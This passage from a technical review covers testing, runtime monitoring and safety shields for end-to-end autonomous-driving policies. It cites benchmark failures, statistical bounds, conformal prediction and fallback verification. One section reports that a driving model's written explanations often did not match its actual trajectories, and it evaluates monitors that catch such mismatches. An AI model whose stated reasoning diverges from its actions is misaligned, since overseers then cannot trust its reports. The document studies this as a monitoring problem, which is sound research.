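| Crossing at a give-way sign | None ever waited safely | Three sometimes waited safely |
| Crossing at traffic lights | Transfuser always stopped, InterFuser and MILE never did, and LMDrive failed throughout | Three could both stop and go safely |

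Li and colleagues judge that the two groups had comparable overall failure rates, though the end-to-end autopilots had additional faults. LMDrive often turned right at a junction when its route went straight, and sometimes ended up on the pavement.

The end-to-end autopilots also behaved inconsistently. CARLA can deliver slightly different sensor data for the same situation, so the researchers ran each test five times. In one merging test, InterFuser merged safely twice, waited safely once, hit the other car once and was hit by it once. All four autopilots failed some tests despite passing harder ones. InterFuser, for example, sometimes crashed when the stationary car beyond the merge was further away, which should have made the task easier. Passing a test at the most difficult distance therefore doesn't show that an autopilot would pass the easier ones, as it would if performance got steadily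 worse with difficulty.

InterFuser and MILE both drove through a plain red light when Li and colleagues tested them on one. The critical tests had missed this because they always began as the light turned yellow, when going was often permissible. Both systems usually cleared the junction in time in those tests, so they seemed to drive almost correctly. Ordinary benchmark routes did reveal the problem, with MILE running 1.71 red lights per kilometre on one set of routes and LMDrive running 2.89 on another.

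The benchmark's headline score partly hides such violations. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.7 each time the car runs a red light, so a car that completes the route but runs one red light still scores 70 out of 100.

### Tests from 2026

Newer end-to-end policies do much better on standard benchmarks. LEAD, which uses cameras, laser and radar, scores 94.70 out of 100 on the Bench2Drive benchmark. SimLingo, a vision-language model that drives from camera images alone, scores 85.07. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested both in 100 new CARLA scenarios. Of these, 75 involve roadworks, 10 involve pedestrians stepping into the road, and 15 involve people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. LEAD's score fell to 39.95 and SimLingo's to 41.00.

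LEAD ran a red light on three of the 100 routes and SimLingo on six. Seven of these nine routes were in clear daylight, although only a third of all routes were, so poor visibility is unlikely to be the main cause. The counts are too small to conclude much more. The scenarios were also designed by hand to be difficult, so the new scores describe how the policies handle difficult situations and don't estimate how well they drive in everyday conditions.

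*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) focuses on rules, with automatic checks for 34 traffic signs and 5,800 test scenes in which obeying the sign requires a decision. For example, the forbidden road may be the shortest way to the destination, or a line of cars with priority may set off just as the ego vehicle arrives. Eight standard planners obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of the scenes.

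These figures are weaker evidence against learned driving than they appear. Five of the eight planners are variants of one simple car-following formula. None of them is end-to-end in the strict sense, because they receive a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. Smirnova and colleagues also had to add an input for signs to PlanT-2 before retraining it to obey them, which suggests that the original version never received the signs. The benchmark does show that a planner can do well on the usual measures without taking signs into account.

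### Whose fault is it?

A search that counts every crash as a failure will find crashes that no driver could have avoided. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find such crashes, and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. They improved the results by building knowledge of driving into the search. *From Particles to Perils* (2026), which searches for dangerous scenarios in CARLA, still counts any collision between the ego vehicle and another vehicle as a safety violation. LawBreaker can place an obstacle anywhere on the map, and its developers give the example of a meteorite on a pedestrian crossing.

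Ordinary simulated traffic has the same problem. Li and colleagues examined 104 accidents in normal benchmark traffic and found that the other vehicle was at fault in 25. The benchmark still lowered the autopilot's score for those 25.

It can be hard to tell from a result whether the policy could have avoided the collision. In one stormy night scene in *Safe2Drive*, a child runs into the road. SimLingo's camera shows the child 0.65 seconds before the car hits them at 35.9 km/h, or about 10 m/s. The car covers about 6.5 m in that time. With the constants from the German safe-distance rule (a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s²), it would need 8 m to stop, so it could not have stopped in time even on a dry road. LEAD had 1.2 seconds and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. At about that speed, it would have covered 6.9 m and needed only 3.4 m to stop, so it could probably have avoided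 the collision. Sahu and colleagues report that neither policy braked steadily.

SimLingo may still be at fault, since a careful driver might have gone more slowly on such a night. A tester who discards every crash that was unavoidable in the last second would also discard those that the policy made unavoidable by driving too fast beforehand.

Collisions raise this difficulty more than most traffic rules do. Other road users' behaviour rarely excuses a policy for running a red light, for example. If others can force a driver to break a rule, its formula can include an exemption, as the German distance rule does. Testers can also generate only scenarios with a safe way out, as Li and colleagues did, but this requires a calculation for each type of situation and has so far involved only a few vehicles at a time.

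### When a search finds nothing

Random testing can support a statistical claim even if it finds no violations. Suppose a policy breaks a rule in a fraction p of all runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

If 3,000 runs produce no violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1% per run, because at any higher rate the probability of 3,000 clean runs would be below 5%. The true rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean one violation every 1,000 km if each run covers one kilometre. Lowering the bound to one violation per million kilometres takes about 3 million clean runs, and the count restarts after each update because a retrained network is a different policy.

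The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the scenarios. If the generator never produces snow, the result provides no information about driving in snow. The bound is also loose for rules that rarely apply. If the car overtakes a cyclist in only 20 of the 3,000 runs, the bound on the violation rate for that manoeuvre is about 14%.

In *STADA*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the situations covered by driving rules arise in simulation. They took rules based on Virginia's driving laws and identified 15 distinct situations in which the rules apply, such as arriving at a junction after another car. In 80 simulations with random traffic, InterFuser encountered three of the 15 and a newer version of Transfuser encountered two. With ten times as many vehicles on the road, each encountered five. When Saha and colleagues built the scenes from the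 rules' formulas, placing the vehicles and planning their routes to fit, each encountered 12. Neither autopilot overtook a car by using the oncoming lane, so the rule for that manoeuvre remained untested. The study did not measure how often the autopilots broke the rules in the situations they encountered.

A directed search gives no bound of this kind, because it chooses each scenario in light of earlier results. Its runs are neither independent nor typical of any traffic, so they also can't show how often violations would occur in traffic. LawBreaker found 173 accident cases in about 10,000 runs, or 1.7%, but its search kept returning to scenarios that had nearly produced a violation, so Apollo might crash far less often in randomly drawn scenes.

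Directed search is valuable because random testing misses rare failures. If a policy fails only in a situation that occurs once in 100,000 runs, 3,000 random runs have a 3% chance of including it. Importance sampling combines the two approaches by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and giving them less weight in the result. If hard braking by the car in front occurs in one run in 1,000, and the tester raises this to one in ten, each violation in those runs counts as one-hundredth of a violation. The tester has to know how common the event is in real traffic, and there may be no such figure for unusual combinations of events.

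### From the simulator to the road

A simulator can produce violations that would not happen on a road. Sun and colleagues mention delays in the messages between the simulator and Apollo, which might make a car react late. They reproduced every violation at least three times, but accept that the simulator may still have caused some of them. A simulator can also miss violations, because it lacks some of the things that cause real cars to make mistakes.

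An end-to-end policy is more exposed to these errors than Apollo was, because its decisions depend on every detail of the rendered image. The six end-to-end policies described above partly avoid the problem because they learned to drive in CARLA and were tested on the same kind of images. But their failures are therefore only indirect evidence about policies trained on real roads, such as Tesla's or Wayve's. None of these studies tested a policy that drives customers' cars.

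Companies could run such searches on their own policies, but *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked practitioners about published testing methods, found practical obstacles. The practitioners considered evolutionary search promising. However, a search has to move the other cars and see how the policy reacts, and many of their scenarios were recordings of real drives that they could not freely change. Their systems also did not yet support changing scenarios on a large scale.

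Testers can also drive a real car on a real road and simulate only the traffic. Jian and colleagues tested their 20 automated driving systems this way. The cars drove through 15 scenarios in which virtual vehicles appeared at set moments to provoke a violation. A computer in the boot received the positions of the real and virtual vehicles and checked them against the law. The tyres, brakes and road surface are real, and a mistake can't injure anyone in the other vehicle. To test an end-to-end policy, the testers would also have to draw the virtual vehicles into the camera images as the car drives, which brings back part of the problem of realistic rendering.

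## Monitoring a policy while it drives

A monitor evaluates the specification on the road, in whatever situations the car encounters. It has to do this before the drive is over, using sensor data instead of a simulator's exact positions.

### Verdicts on an unfinished drive

A temporal-logic formula is true or false of a whole trace, but a monitor has only the part recorded so far. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual solution, which is to consider every way the trace could continue. The verdict is "satisfied" if all continuations satisfy the formula, "violated" if all of them violate it, and "not yet decided" otherwise.

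Many traffic rules stay undecided for most of a drive. A monitor can report a violation of "always below 90 km/h" as soon as the car reaches 90, but it can't confirm that the car has satisfied the rule until the drive ends. For "eventually reaches its destination", the monitor can confirm success when the car arrives, but it can't report a violation while the drive continues.

When a rule has a deadline, a monitor can decide by then whether the policy has complied, but usually too late to prevent a violation. Suppose a rule requires a car to stop within 3 seconds of a signal, and the policy ignores the signal. The car is travelling at 12 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², so it needs at least 12/8 = 1.5 seconds to stop.

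| Time since signal | Speed | Verdict | Can the car still comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 m/s | not yet decided | yes |
| 1 s | 12 m/s | not yet decided | yes |
| 2 s | 12 m/s | not yet decided | no |
| 3 s | 12 m/s | violated | no |

At 2 seconds the verdict is still inconclusive because the formula contains no braking limit, so the possible continuations include one in which the car stops instantly. Adding the limit would bring the verdict forward to just after 1.5 seconds, when the violation becomes certain and can no longer be prevented. A useful warning has to come before then, so it will sometimes be wrong.

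Formulas about the past don't need the third verdict. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, use only operators such as "at all times in the last four steps", which a monitor can always evaluate immediately. The German safe-distance rule also uses only past-time operators inside its "always", so a monitor can determine at every moment whether the driver is too close. Monitors for such formulas give no advance warning of a violation.

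### Forecasts and their margin of error

A predictive monitor fills in the missing part of the trace with a forecast and evaluates the formula on the result. *REDriver* uses Apollo's planned trajectory as the forecast. In the example above, if the plan kept the car at 12 m/s for the next few seconds, the monitor would detect the coming violation as soon as the signal appeared.

The forecast may be wrong, however, so the monitor needs a margin of safety. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that derives one from past errors. Lindemann and colleagues apply it to robustness as follows:

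1. Record k drives by the same policy, called calibration drives.
2. Cut each recording off at the same point and forecast the rest. Subtract the robustness of what really happened from the robustness of the forecast. A positive result means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the acceptable share of failures. This error is the margin C.
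4. On a new drive, clear the car only if the forecast's robustness is greater than C.

With 200 calibration drives and δ = 5%, p is 191. If the new drive resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 201 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 191st error is at least 191/201, or just over 95%. If C is 0.4 m, the monitor clears the car when the forecast leaves 0.6 m to spare but not when it leaves 0.3 m, even though both forecasts comply with the rule. The calculation works for any forecasting method, but a poor one makes C large, so the monitor rarely clears the car.

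Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on two learned controllers that steer a car round a long left-hand bend. After the first ten seconds, the car had to stay within a fixed distance of the lane's centre. For each controller, they used 700 drives to train a forecasting network, 200 to compute the margin and 100 to test it. The error stayed within the margin on 95 of each controller's 100 test drives, which was the intended rate. The monitor wrongly cleared one drive by the first controller and none by the second.

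Another method puts a margin around every forecast state instead of around the final score. This shows which part of a formula is at risk, but the forecast has to stay within its margin at all steps at once, so the method divides δ by the number of steps. In a test with a simulated F-16 and 200 steps, each step's share was 0.025%. Even with 5,680 calibration flights, the margin at each step had to be the largest error in the whole set.

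Coverage of 95% means that the monitor wrongly clears at most 5% of all drives, which can be more than 5% of the drives it clears. If a policy breaks the rule on 1% of its drives, even a monitor that clears every drive meets this limit. For rare violations, the limit δ must be much smaller, and the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 calibration drives to give any margin. That is 19 drives for a limit of 5% and 99,999 for a limit of one in 100,000.

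Coverage is also an average. If nine drives in ten take place by day, a monitor could have 99% coverage by day and 59% at night and still reach 95% overall. Like the bounds from random testing, the coverage guarantee no longer holds when developers retrain the policy or the car moves to another city. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) describes a wider margin that keeps its coverage if conditions change moderately, but somebody has to decide in advance how large a change to allow for.

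### Deciding whether a predicate holds

A monitor can't reliably check whether a policy follows the rules if it has wrong information about the scene, such as the colour of a traffic light. Manas and colleagues list reliable perception as one of the main challenges for legal compliance. It is probably the hardest part of monitoring an end-to-end policy, because the policy doesn't output facts about the scene that the monitor can read.

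Whether the monitor's perception fails in the same situations as the policy's matters more than how often it fails. Suppose a policy misses one red light in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If the errors are unrelated, the monitor catches 99% of the lights that the policy misses. If the monitor misses every light that the policy misses, it catches none of them, even though its error rate is still one in 100.

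### Separate detectors and maps

The most direct solution is to give the monitor its own object detector and traffic-light classifier, with a map for lanes and stop lines. The monitor will then approve running a red light it fails to detect, and raise a false alarm over a pedestrian who isn't there. An outdated map can also make it apply the wrong rule, for instance where roadworks have moved a stop line.

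A separate detector is less likely than the other solutions to fail at the same time as the policy, especially if it is trained on different data and uses laser or radar as well as cameras. Their errors are still correlated, because low sun can blind every camera on the car and a lorry can hide a pedestrian from all of the car's sensors.

*Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems* justifies a redundant monitor by arguing that it can be much simpler than the system it watches. This is true of a monitor that compares speed with a limit. But recognising a temporary traffic light in the rain is difficult for any system, and a monitor simple enough to inspect may well do it worse than the policy.

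The monitor can at least account for its own uncertainty. Conformal prediction also works for classifiers, where it returns a set of labels (such as "red or yellow") that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The monitor can then evaluate the rule for each label and leave the verdict open if the results differ. Large sets would leave most verdicts open. Manas and colleagues describe a method that removes labels inconsistent with the rest of the scene and reduces this uncertainty by up to 80%.

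Hoxha and colleagues skip the labels and train a network to estimate the predicates' margins directly from images. They tested it on 567 scenes from Waymo's public driving data, with a target of 90% coverage. The monitor reports "safe" or "uncertain". It certified an easy rule, keeping clear of whatever is in front, at 96.9% of all moments. It certified a harder rule, which the cars actually satisfied at 62% of moments, at 32.6%, and 8.6% of those certificates were wrong. Wrong certificates made up 2.8% of all moments, within the permitted 10%. When the guarantee had to hold throughout a scene, the monitor certified only 4.3% of moments.

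These results came from favourable conditions. The network received small bird's-eye drawings of the recorded traffic instead of camera images, so it did not have to detect cars in fog or glare.

When a rule covers a period of several steps, a network can estimate the clearance at each step and the monitor can take the minimum, or the network can estimate the minimum over the whole period directly. With step-by-step estimates, the margin must cover the worst error at any step, so it grows with the period. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the margin reached 2.25 for a period of 16 steps, compared with 0.56 for the direct estimate. The direct estimate was slightly worse for very short periods because it is harder to learn.

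### Information read out of the driving network

Many driving networks compute internal features of the scene before they output a trajectory, and a small additional network, called a head, can turn these features into labels. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) does this for a driving model called AutoMoT, using heads that detect objects and produce a labelled bird's-eye view from the camera and laser features the model already uses. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) adds a head that outputs the traffic light's state and the stop line's position.

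A monitor head that reads the policy's features adds little computation, since the policy has already done the heavy processing, but it misses whatever the features miss. If the features contain no trace of a red light, the policy drives on and the head reports no red light. The monitor can catch a trajectory that runs a red light when the features do contain the light. Driving networks can make both kinds of mistake.

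Training the head can add further errors. The labels in *RedLight-VLA* came from an existing perception system, so the head learns that system's mistakes too. The same system also labels the test data, so a head that copied every mistake would get a perfect score.

### Formulas over image embeddings

Embedding Temporal Logic, or ETL, does without labels. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, start from encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding. General-purpose encoders tend to give similar scenes embeddings that lie close together. An engineer defines a predicate by choosing reference images of, say, a robot's gripper with nothing in it. The predicate holds if the current image is close enough to one of them:

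```
distance(current image, nearest reference image) ≤ ε
```

"Always", "until" and the other operators then work as usual. The predicate's robustness is ε minus the distance. In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances over four time steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The rule "always empty" holds for the first three steps and fails at the fourth, when the gripper closes on an object and the robustness falls to about −0.02.

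The monitor's detections depend heavily on the threshold ε, which Kapoor and colleagues set using recordings in which they know when the concept applies. They either balance misses against false detections or use conformal prediction to limit misses. In a simulated navigation task, conformal prediction raised the share of true cases that the monitor recognised from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%.

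Whether a generous threshold is cautious depends on the predicate. It errs on the safe side for "the light is red", which triggers a duty to stop. But "the crossing is clear" permits the car to go, so a generous threshold makes the monitor approve more often when somebody is in the way.

ETL performed well on recordings of real robot arms. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false detections into one number between 0 and 1, averaged 0.813, while Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, scored 0.390 on the same task. ETL also got the order of events right in four of five recordings. It failed on the fifth because different stages of the task looked too much alike. On a simulated sorting task, its F1 score was only 0.593.

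Nobody has reported results on roads, where the method would probably struggle with some rules. A red light and a green one differ in only a few pixels of a large image, so the two scenes may have almost the same embedding. It is also hard to specify a gap of 32.7 m with reference images.

The embedding of an unfamiliar scene, such as a traffic light half covered in snow, may be far from that of every reference image. The result then depends on how the engineer wrote the rule. If the reference images show red lights, the monitor detects none and raises no alarm. If they show scenes where it is safe to go, the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor with its own encoder may still work when the policy fails, but one that uses the policy's encoder has the same blind spots as a head. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that people can't fully interpret these predicates, so a lawyer would have little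 to check beyond the reference images.

### A monitor for Chinese traffic law

*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2024) presents a monitor that covers six provisions of Chinese traffic law, written in metric temporal logic. Each formula has the form "if the trigger applies, the judgment must hold". The monitor evaluates a judgment only after its trigger, such as touching a lane line, occurs.

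The researchers ran it on drone recordings of 53,761 vehicle trajectories on motorways and 30,953 trajectories of vehicles and pedestrians at city junctions. The last column gives the share of vehicles subject to each rule that broke it.

| Rule | What the monitor requires | Violators |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on motorways | The posted limits, or 100–120 km/h in the left of two lanes | 95% |
| Following distance | More than 50 m at speeds below 100 km/h | 84% |
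| Driving on a lane line | No more than 6 s | 4% |
| Changing lane without impeding others | More than 1.8 s to a collision with the car in front, and a gap to the car behind that depends on both speeds | 19% |
| Traffic lights | Not crossing or standing on the stop line on red, or on yellow unless already there | 10% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | Reaching the crossing point more than 3.4 s before the oncoming car | 2% |

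The law sets the speeds and the 50 m following distance. Traffic was slightly congested, so most drivers could not reach the minimum speed or keep that distance. One flagged vehicle was travelling at 55.5 km/h, 19.7 m behind the vehicle ahead. Without an exception for congestion, a monitor flags nearly every driver in such traffic, so its reports are useless for finding bad drivers.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues based their numbers for the vague terms on how people drive. They allowed 6 seconds on a lane line because 99% of lane changes took no longer. They defined "impede" by whether the other driver had to brake noticeably or swerve, and whether the gap was physically safe.

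The researchers report errors for only two of these thresholds and give no overall accuracy. The lane-change threshold wrongly flagged 160 lane changes and missed 8 violations, with a false-positive rate of 24%. The left-turn threshold wrongly flagged 9 turns and missed 42 violations, with a false-positive rate of 6%. The researchers write that a monitor for enforcement should avoid false positives, so it is surprising that they chose a lane-change threshold with a 24% rate. They also measured these errors against their own definition of interference, on the same recordings that they used to set the thresholds.

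Yu, Zhao and colleagues then installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three violations on a test road. It detected all three, and each evaluation took about 1.3 milliseconds. The verdict on the lane-line violation came late. The vehicle touched the line at 30 seconds, and the monitor reported a violation at 36.

Neither the test on drone recordings nor the test in the vehicle shows what happens when perception is wrong. The recordings contain accurate positions. In the vehicle, the monitor used the driving system's own perception, so it would miss any car that the system missed.

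### Comparing a trajectory with the stated reasoning

For driving models that write out their reasoning, one possible specification is that the car should do what the model wrote it would do. This specification doesn't require translating the law. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) built monitors that check this and tested them on Alpamayo 1.5, the 10-billion-parameter predecessor of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories cover the next 6.4 seconds.

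They first checked the explanations by hand, using 150 examples from simulated drives. A third were unreliable, mostly because they referred to something that wasn't there, such as a car "ahead" that was in the next lane. Explanations for following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but those for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory that came with them.

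A monitor has to compare a sentence with a list of positions. The simplest version looks for set phrases and matches them to types of movement. The others use an AI model, called the judge, to rate the match from 1 to 5, and raise an alarm at 1 or 2. Positions alone can mislead the judge on a bend. In one example, the text described a small move to the left, but the car ended up 6.58 m to the right of its original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, it had moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, as described. The "lane-aware" monitor also gives the judge the car's position relative to the lane centre.

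| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches detected (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set phrases | none | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Positions only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | not measured |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

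The best monitor detected 81% of mismatches and raised false alarms on 5% of matching plans. Alpamayo produces ten plans a second. Only Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, nearly kept up, but it raised false alarms on 30% of matching plans.

A mismatch is a sign of danger, though not a reliable one. Of the 26 mismatched trajectories, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 others. The best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Yu, Feng and Elbaum also collected 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, and the lane-aware monitors flagged 7 to 10 of them, depending on the judge.

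These figures cover only explanations that people had already found reliable. A monitor in a moving car would have to identify the reliable ones itself. The comparison also can't detect an error that appears in both outputs. If the model misses a red light, writes "keep lane" and drives straight on, the text and the trajectory agree.

### What to do with a verdict

After a crash, investigators don't need an immediate verdict. They can evaluate the formulas on the recorded drive and repeat the evaluation with a different reaction time or an exception that the original specification lacked. They need the raw sensor data because the car's list of detected objects would omit any pedestrian the detector missed.

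An alarm can also trigger a fallback, such as slowing down or handing over to a simpler driving system. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) replaces the policy's command. False alarms are dangerous here, because needless braking can cause a crash. At ten plans a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean an average of about one false alarm every two seconds, though they would come in clusters because successive plans are alike.

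Yu, Feng and Elbaum tried two ways to make alarms more reliable. Requiring two alarms in a row from the lane-aware monitor with Qwen3.5-4B raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%. When they counted only the lowest rating as an alarm, 77% to 88% of alarms were correct, depending on the judge, but the monitors detected at most 42% of mismatches. They tested the monitors on recorded plans, so we don't know whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

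A monitor that collects data for retraining can mark every suspicious moment in thousands of hours of driving, because people or slower programs can discard the false alarms later. At the most sensitive setting, the judges found at least 88% of mismatches, although more than half of the alarms were false. The training data will still lack situations in which the monitor and the policy made the same mistake. To find those, developers need another source, such as crash reports, complaints from other road users or a random sample of drives that people review in full.

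## Overriding unsafe actions with a proof of safety

A shield replaces unsafe actions before the car carries them out. Its safety proof covers only the shield and a model of the world, so the size of the network doesn't matter. This makes shields attractive for end-to-end policies that are too large to verify.

The proof works by induction. Call a state safe if the car can keep to the rule from then on, whatever the rest of the world does. Suppose the car starts in a safe state, and the shield lets through only actions that lead to another safe state. The car is then in a safe state after the first action, and therefore after every later one. The proof doesn't depend on how the network picks actions, so it would hold even if the network picked them at random.

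### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how a computer can construct such a shield from a temporal-logic formula:

1. Translate the formula into a state machine, or automaton, that reads the trace one step at a time. Its current state records whatever the rule needs to remember, such as how long a car has been standing at a stop sign. A violation leads to an error state.
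2. Write a second automaton as a simplified model of the world, which specifies what the car might observe after each action. It can omit everything that has no bearing on the rule.
3. Combine the two into a game between the car and its environment. In each turn, the environment picks any observation that the model allows, and the car then picks an action. The car loses if the rule's automaton reaches its error state.
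4. Solve the game backwards. Mark every losing state, then every state from which the environment can force the car into a marked state, and repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
5. In each unmarked state, permit only the actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state.

A car is approaching a red light on a road divided into cells. At each step, it can keep its speed or change it by 1, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. From speed v, a car that brakes as hard as possible moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on, so it needs v(v − 1)/2 further cells to stop. The car in the table has been moving 3 cells per step.

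| Cells to the line | Action | New speed | Cells left after the move | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Brake | 2 | 3 | 1 | permits |
| 5 | Keep speed | 3 | 2 | 3 | blocks |
| 5 | Accelerate | 4 | 1 | 6 | blocks |
| 6 | Brake | 2 | 4 | 1 | permits |
| 6 | Keep speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | permits |
| 6 | Accelerate | 4 | 2 | 6 | blocks |

If a car 5 cells from the line keeps its speed of 3, it ends the move 2 cells short of the line. Even with full braking, it then travels 2 cells on the next move and 1 on the move after, so it crosses on red. The backward search finds this in two rounds. It first marks the state "0 cells left, speed 2", because the car crosses from there whatever it does. It then marks "2 cells left, speed 3", because even full braking from there leads to the state already marked.

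In this example the light stays red. If a green light in the model can turn red at any moment, the shield has to slow the car down for green lights too. A car 5 cells from a green light can't keep its speed, because the light might be red one step later, when the car can no longer stop. If the model instead always includes at least one step of yellow before red, and the car may legally cross on yellow, the car can keep its speed and cross on its next move. The traffic rule is the same in both cases, so whether the shield intervenes depends on the model of the light.

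Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields prevent every violation as long as the world fits the model. They also proved that a shield blocks an action only if, in some world that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the policy did next.

A shield can either give the policy a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the policy chooses it. Replacement suits a finished driving network because it requires no change to the network. If the policy ranks several options, the shield can take the highest-ranked permitted one. However, a policy that trains behind a shield may come to depend on it. If training credits an unsafe choice with the reward that its safe replacement earned, training won't teach the policy to avoid that choice, so the shield has to stay in place afterward.

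In a simple simulation, a network with a shield learned to drive round a block without ever hitting a wall, while the same network without one was still crashing at the end of training. Computing the shield took two seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a policy that played the submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images alone, much as an end-to-end driver works from camera images. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. However, the shield got the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, so it didn't have to interpret the image.

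Traffic is much harder to model than these examples. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reports that current methods can handle models with billions of states. But six cars, each with 100 possible positions and 10 possible speeds, already have 10^18 combinations.

The finished shield is usually a huge table of states and permitted actions, which an auditor can hardly read. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generate small decision trees from this table. In one of their examples, the tree shows that the shield permits only braking because an obstacle is less than 5 m away.

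### Accepting a small risk

The shields above treat unlikely events the same as likely ones. If the model includes the possibility of brake failure, they permit hardly any movement. A probabilistic shield uses a model with probabilities and permits an action if the risk of a violation within the next h steps is at most ε. It calculates this risk assuming that the policy will act as safely as possible after the current action.

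That assumption creates a loophole, which Könighofer and colleagues illustrate with two actions. Action A is harmless, action B carries a 10% risk of a violation each time, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield permits B at the first step because the policy could choose A from then on, and it permits B at the next three steps for the same reason. A policy that chooses B all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of a violation. A shield can close the loophole by tracking the risk already taken, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too strict. Since a car makes several decisions a second, a limit on the risk of each decision may allow a much larger risk over a whole journey.

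Könighofer and colleagues tried several values of the limit ε on a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid buildings in gusty wind. With ε at zero, the drone took a long route around the buildings. With ε at 3% or 5%, it flew between them but kept slightly further from the walls than a drone with no shield. Drones with these two limits learned faster and earned more reward than those with no shield or a limit of zero, though lower limits led to fewer collisions.

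### Keeping a fallback ready

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) check each planned trajectory during the drive, because nobody can solve a game in advance for every traffic scene a car might meet. Their goal is "legal safety", which means the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

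Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes how this works. A planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a trajectory. The verifier computes every place that other road users could legally reach at each moment. These regions grow with time, so the proposed trajectory often enters one eventually. Rejecting every such trajectory would leave the car unable to drive in traffic.

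The verifier therefore looks for the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still brake or swerve to safety, and plans an emergency manoeuvre from there. The car may follow the trajectory up to that point. Normally the verifier approves a new trajectory, with a new emergency manoeuvre, long before the car gets there. If it can't, the car follows the last approved trajectory to that point and then performs the manoeuvre. The car starts at a standstill, and its first fallback is to stay there, so by induction it always has a fallback.

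Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car remained safe in all of them. To test the claim that the planner can be arbitrary, they wrote a malicious one for one experiment. It chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side while driving it at about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle. With the experiment's reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking limit of 4 m/s², the car needs at least 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 m to stop from that speed. The emergency manoeuvre stopped the car just in front of the dummy. In other experiments, the car swerved around a foam pedestrian and a simulated vehicle that had cut in.

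Pek and Althoff replayed four human drives on a 17 km route into Munich to find out how often the system would intervene in ordinary traffic. Prediction and planning took about 36 milliseconds per check. In the drive with the most interventions, the system failed to approve the driver's input in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. About 47 of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. Most of the other 54 or so, which were unnecessary, happened because the software lacked right-of-way rules and so predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the driver's path. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

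### Checking a language model's decisions

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies a similar check to a language model that makes driving decisions. It prompts the model with a written description of the scene to produce three decisions, ranked from best to worst, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". It turns each decision into a temporal-logic formula and can add formalised traffic rules. It then computes the reachable set, which here contains every state the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding the other vehicles. If this set becomes empty at any step, no trajectory can carry out the decision, and SanDRA rejects it. The car carries out the highest-ranked decision that passes, or performs an emergency manoeuvre if none does.

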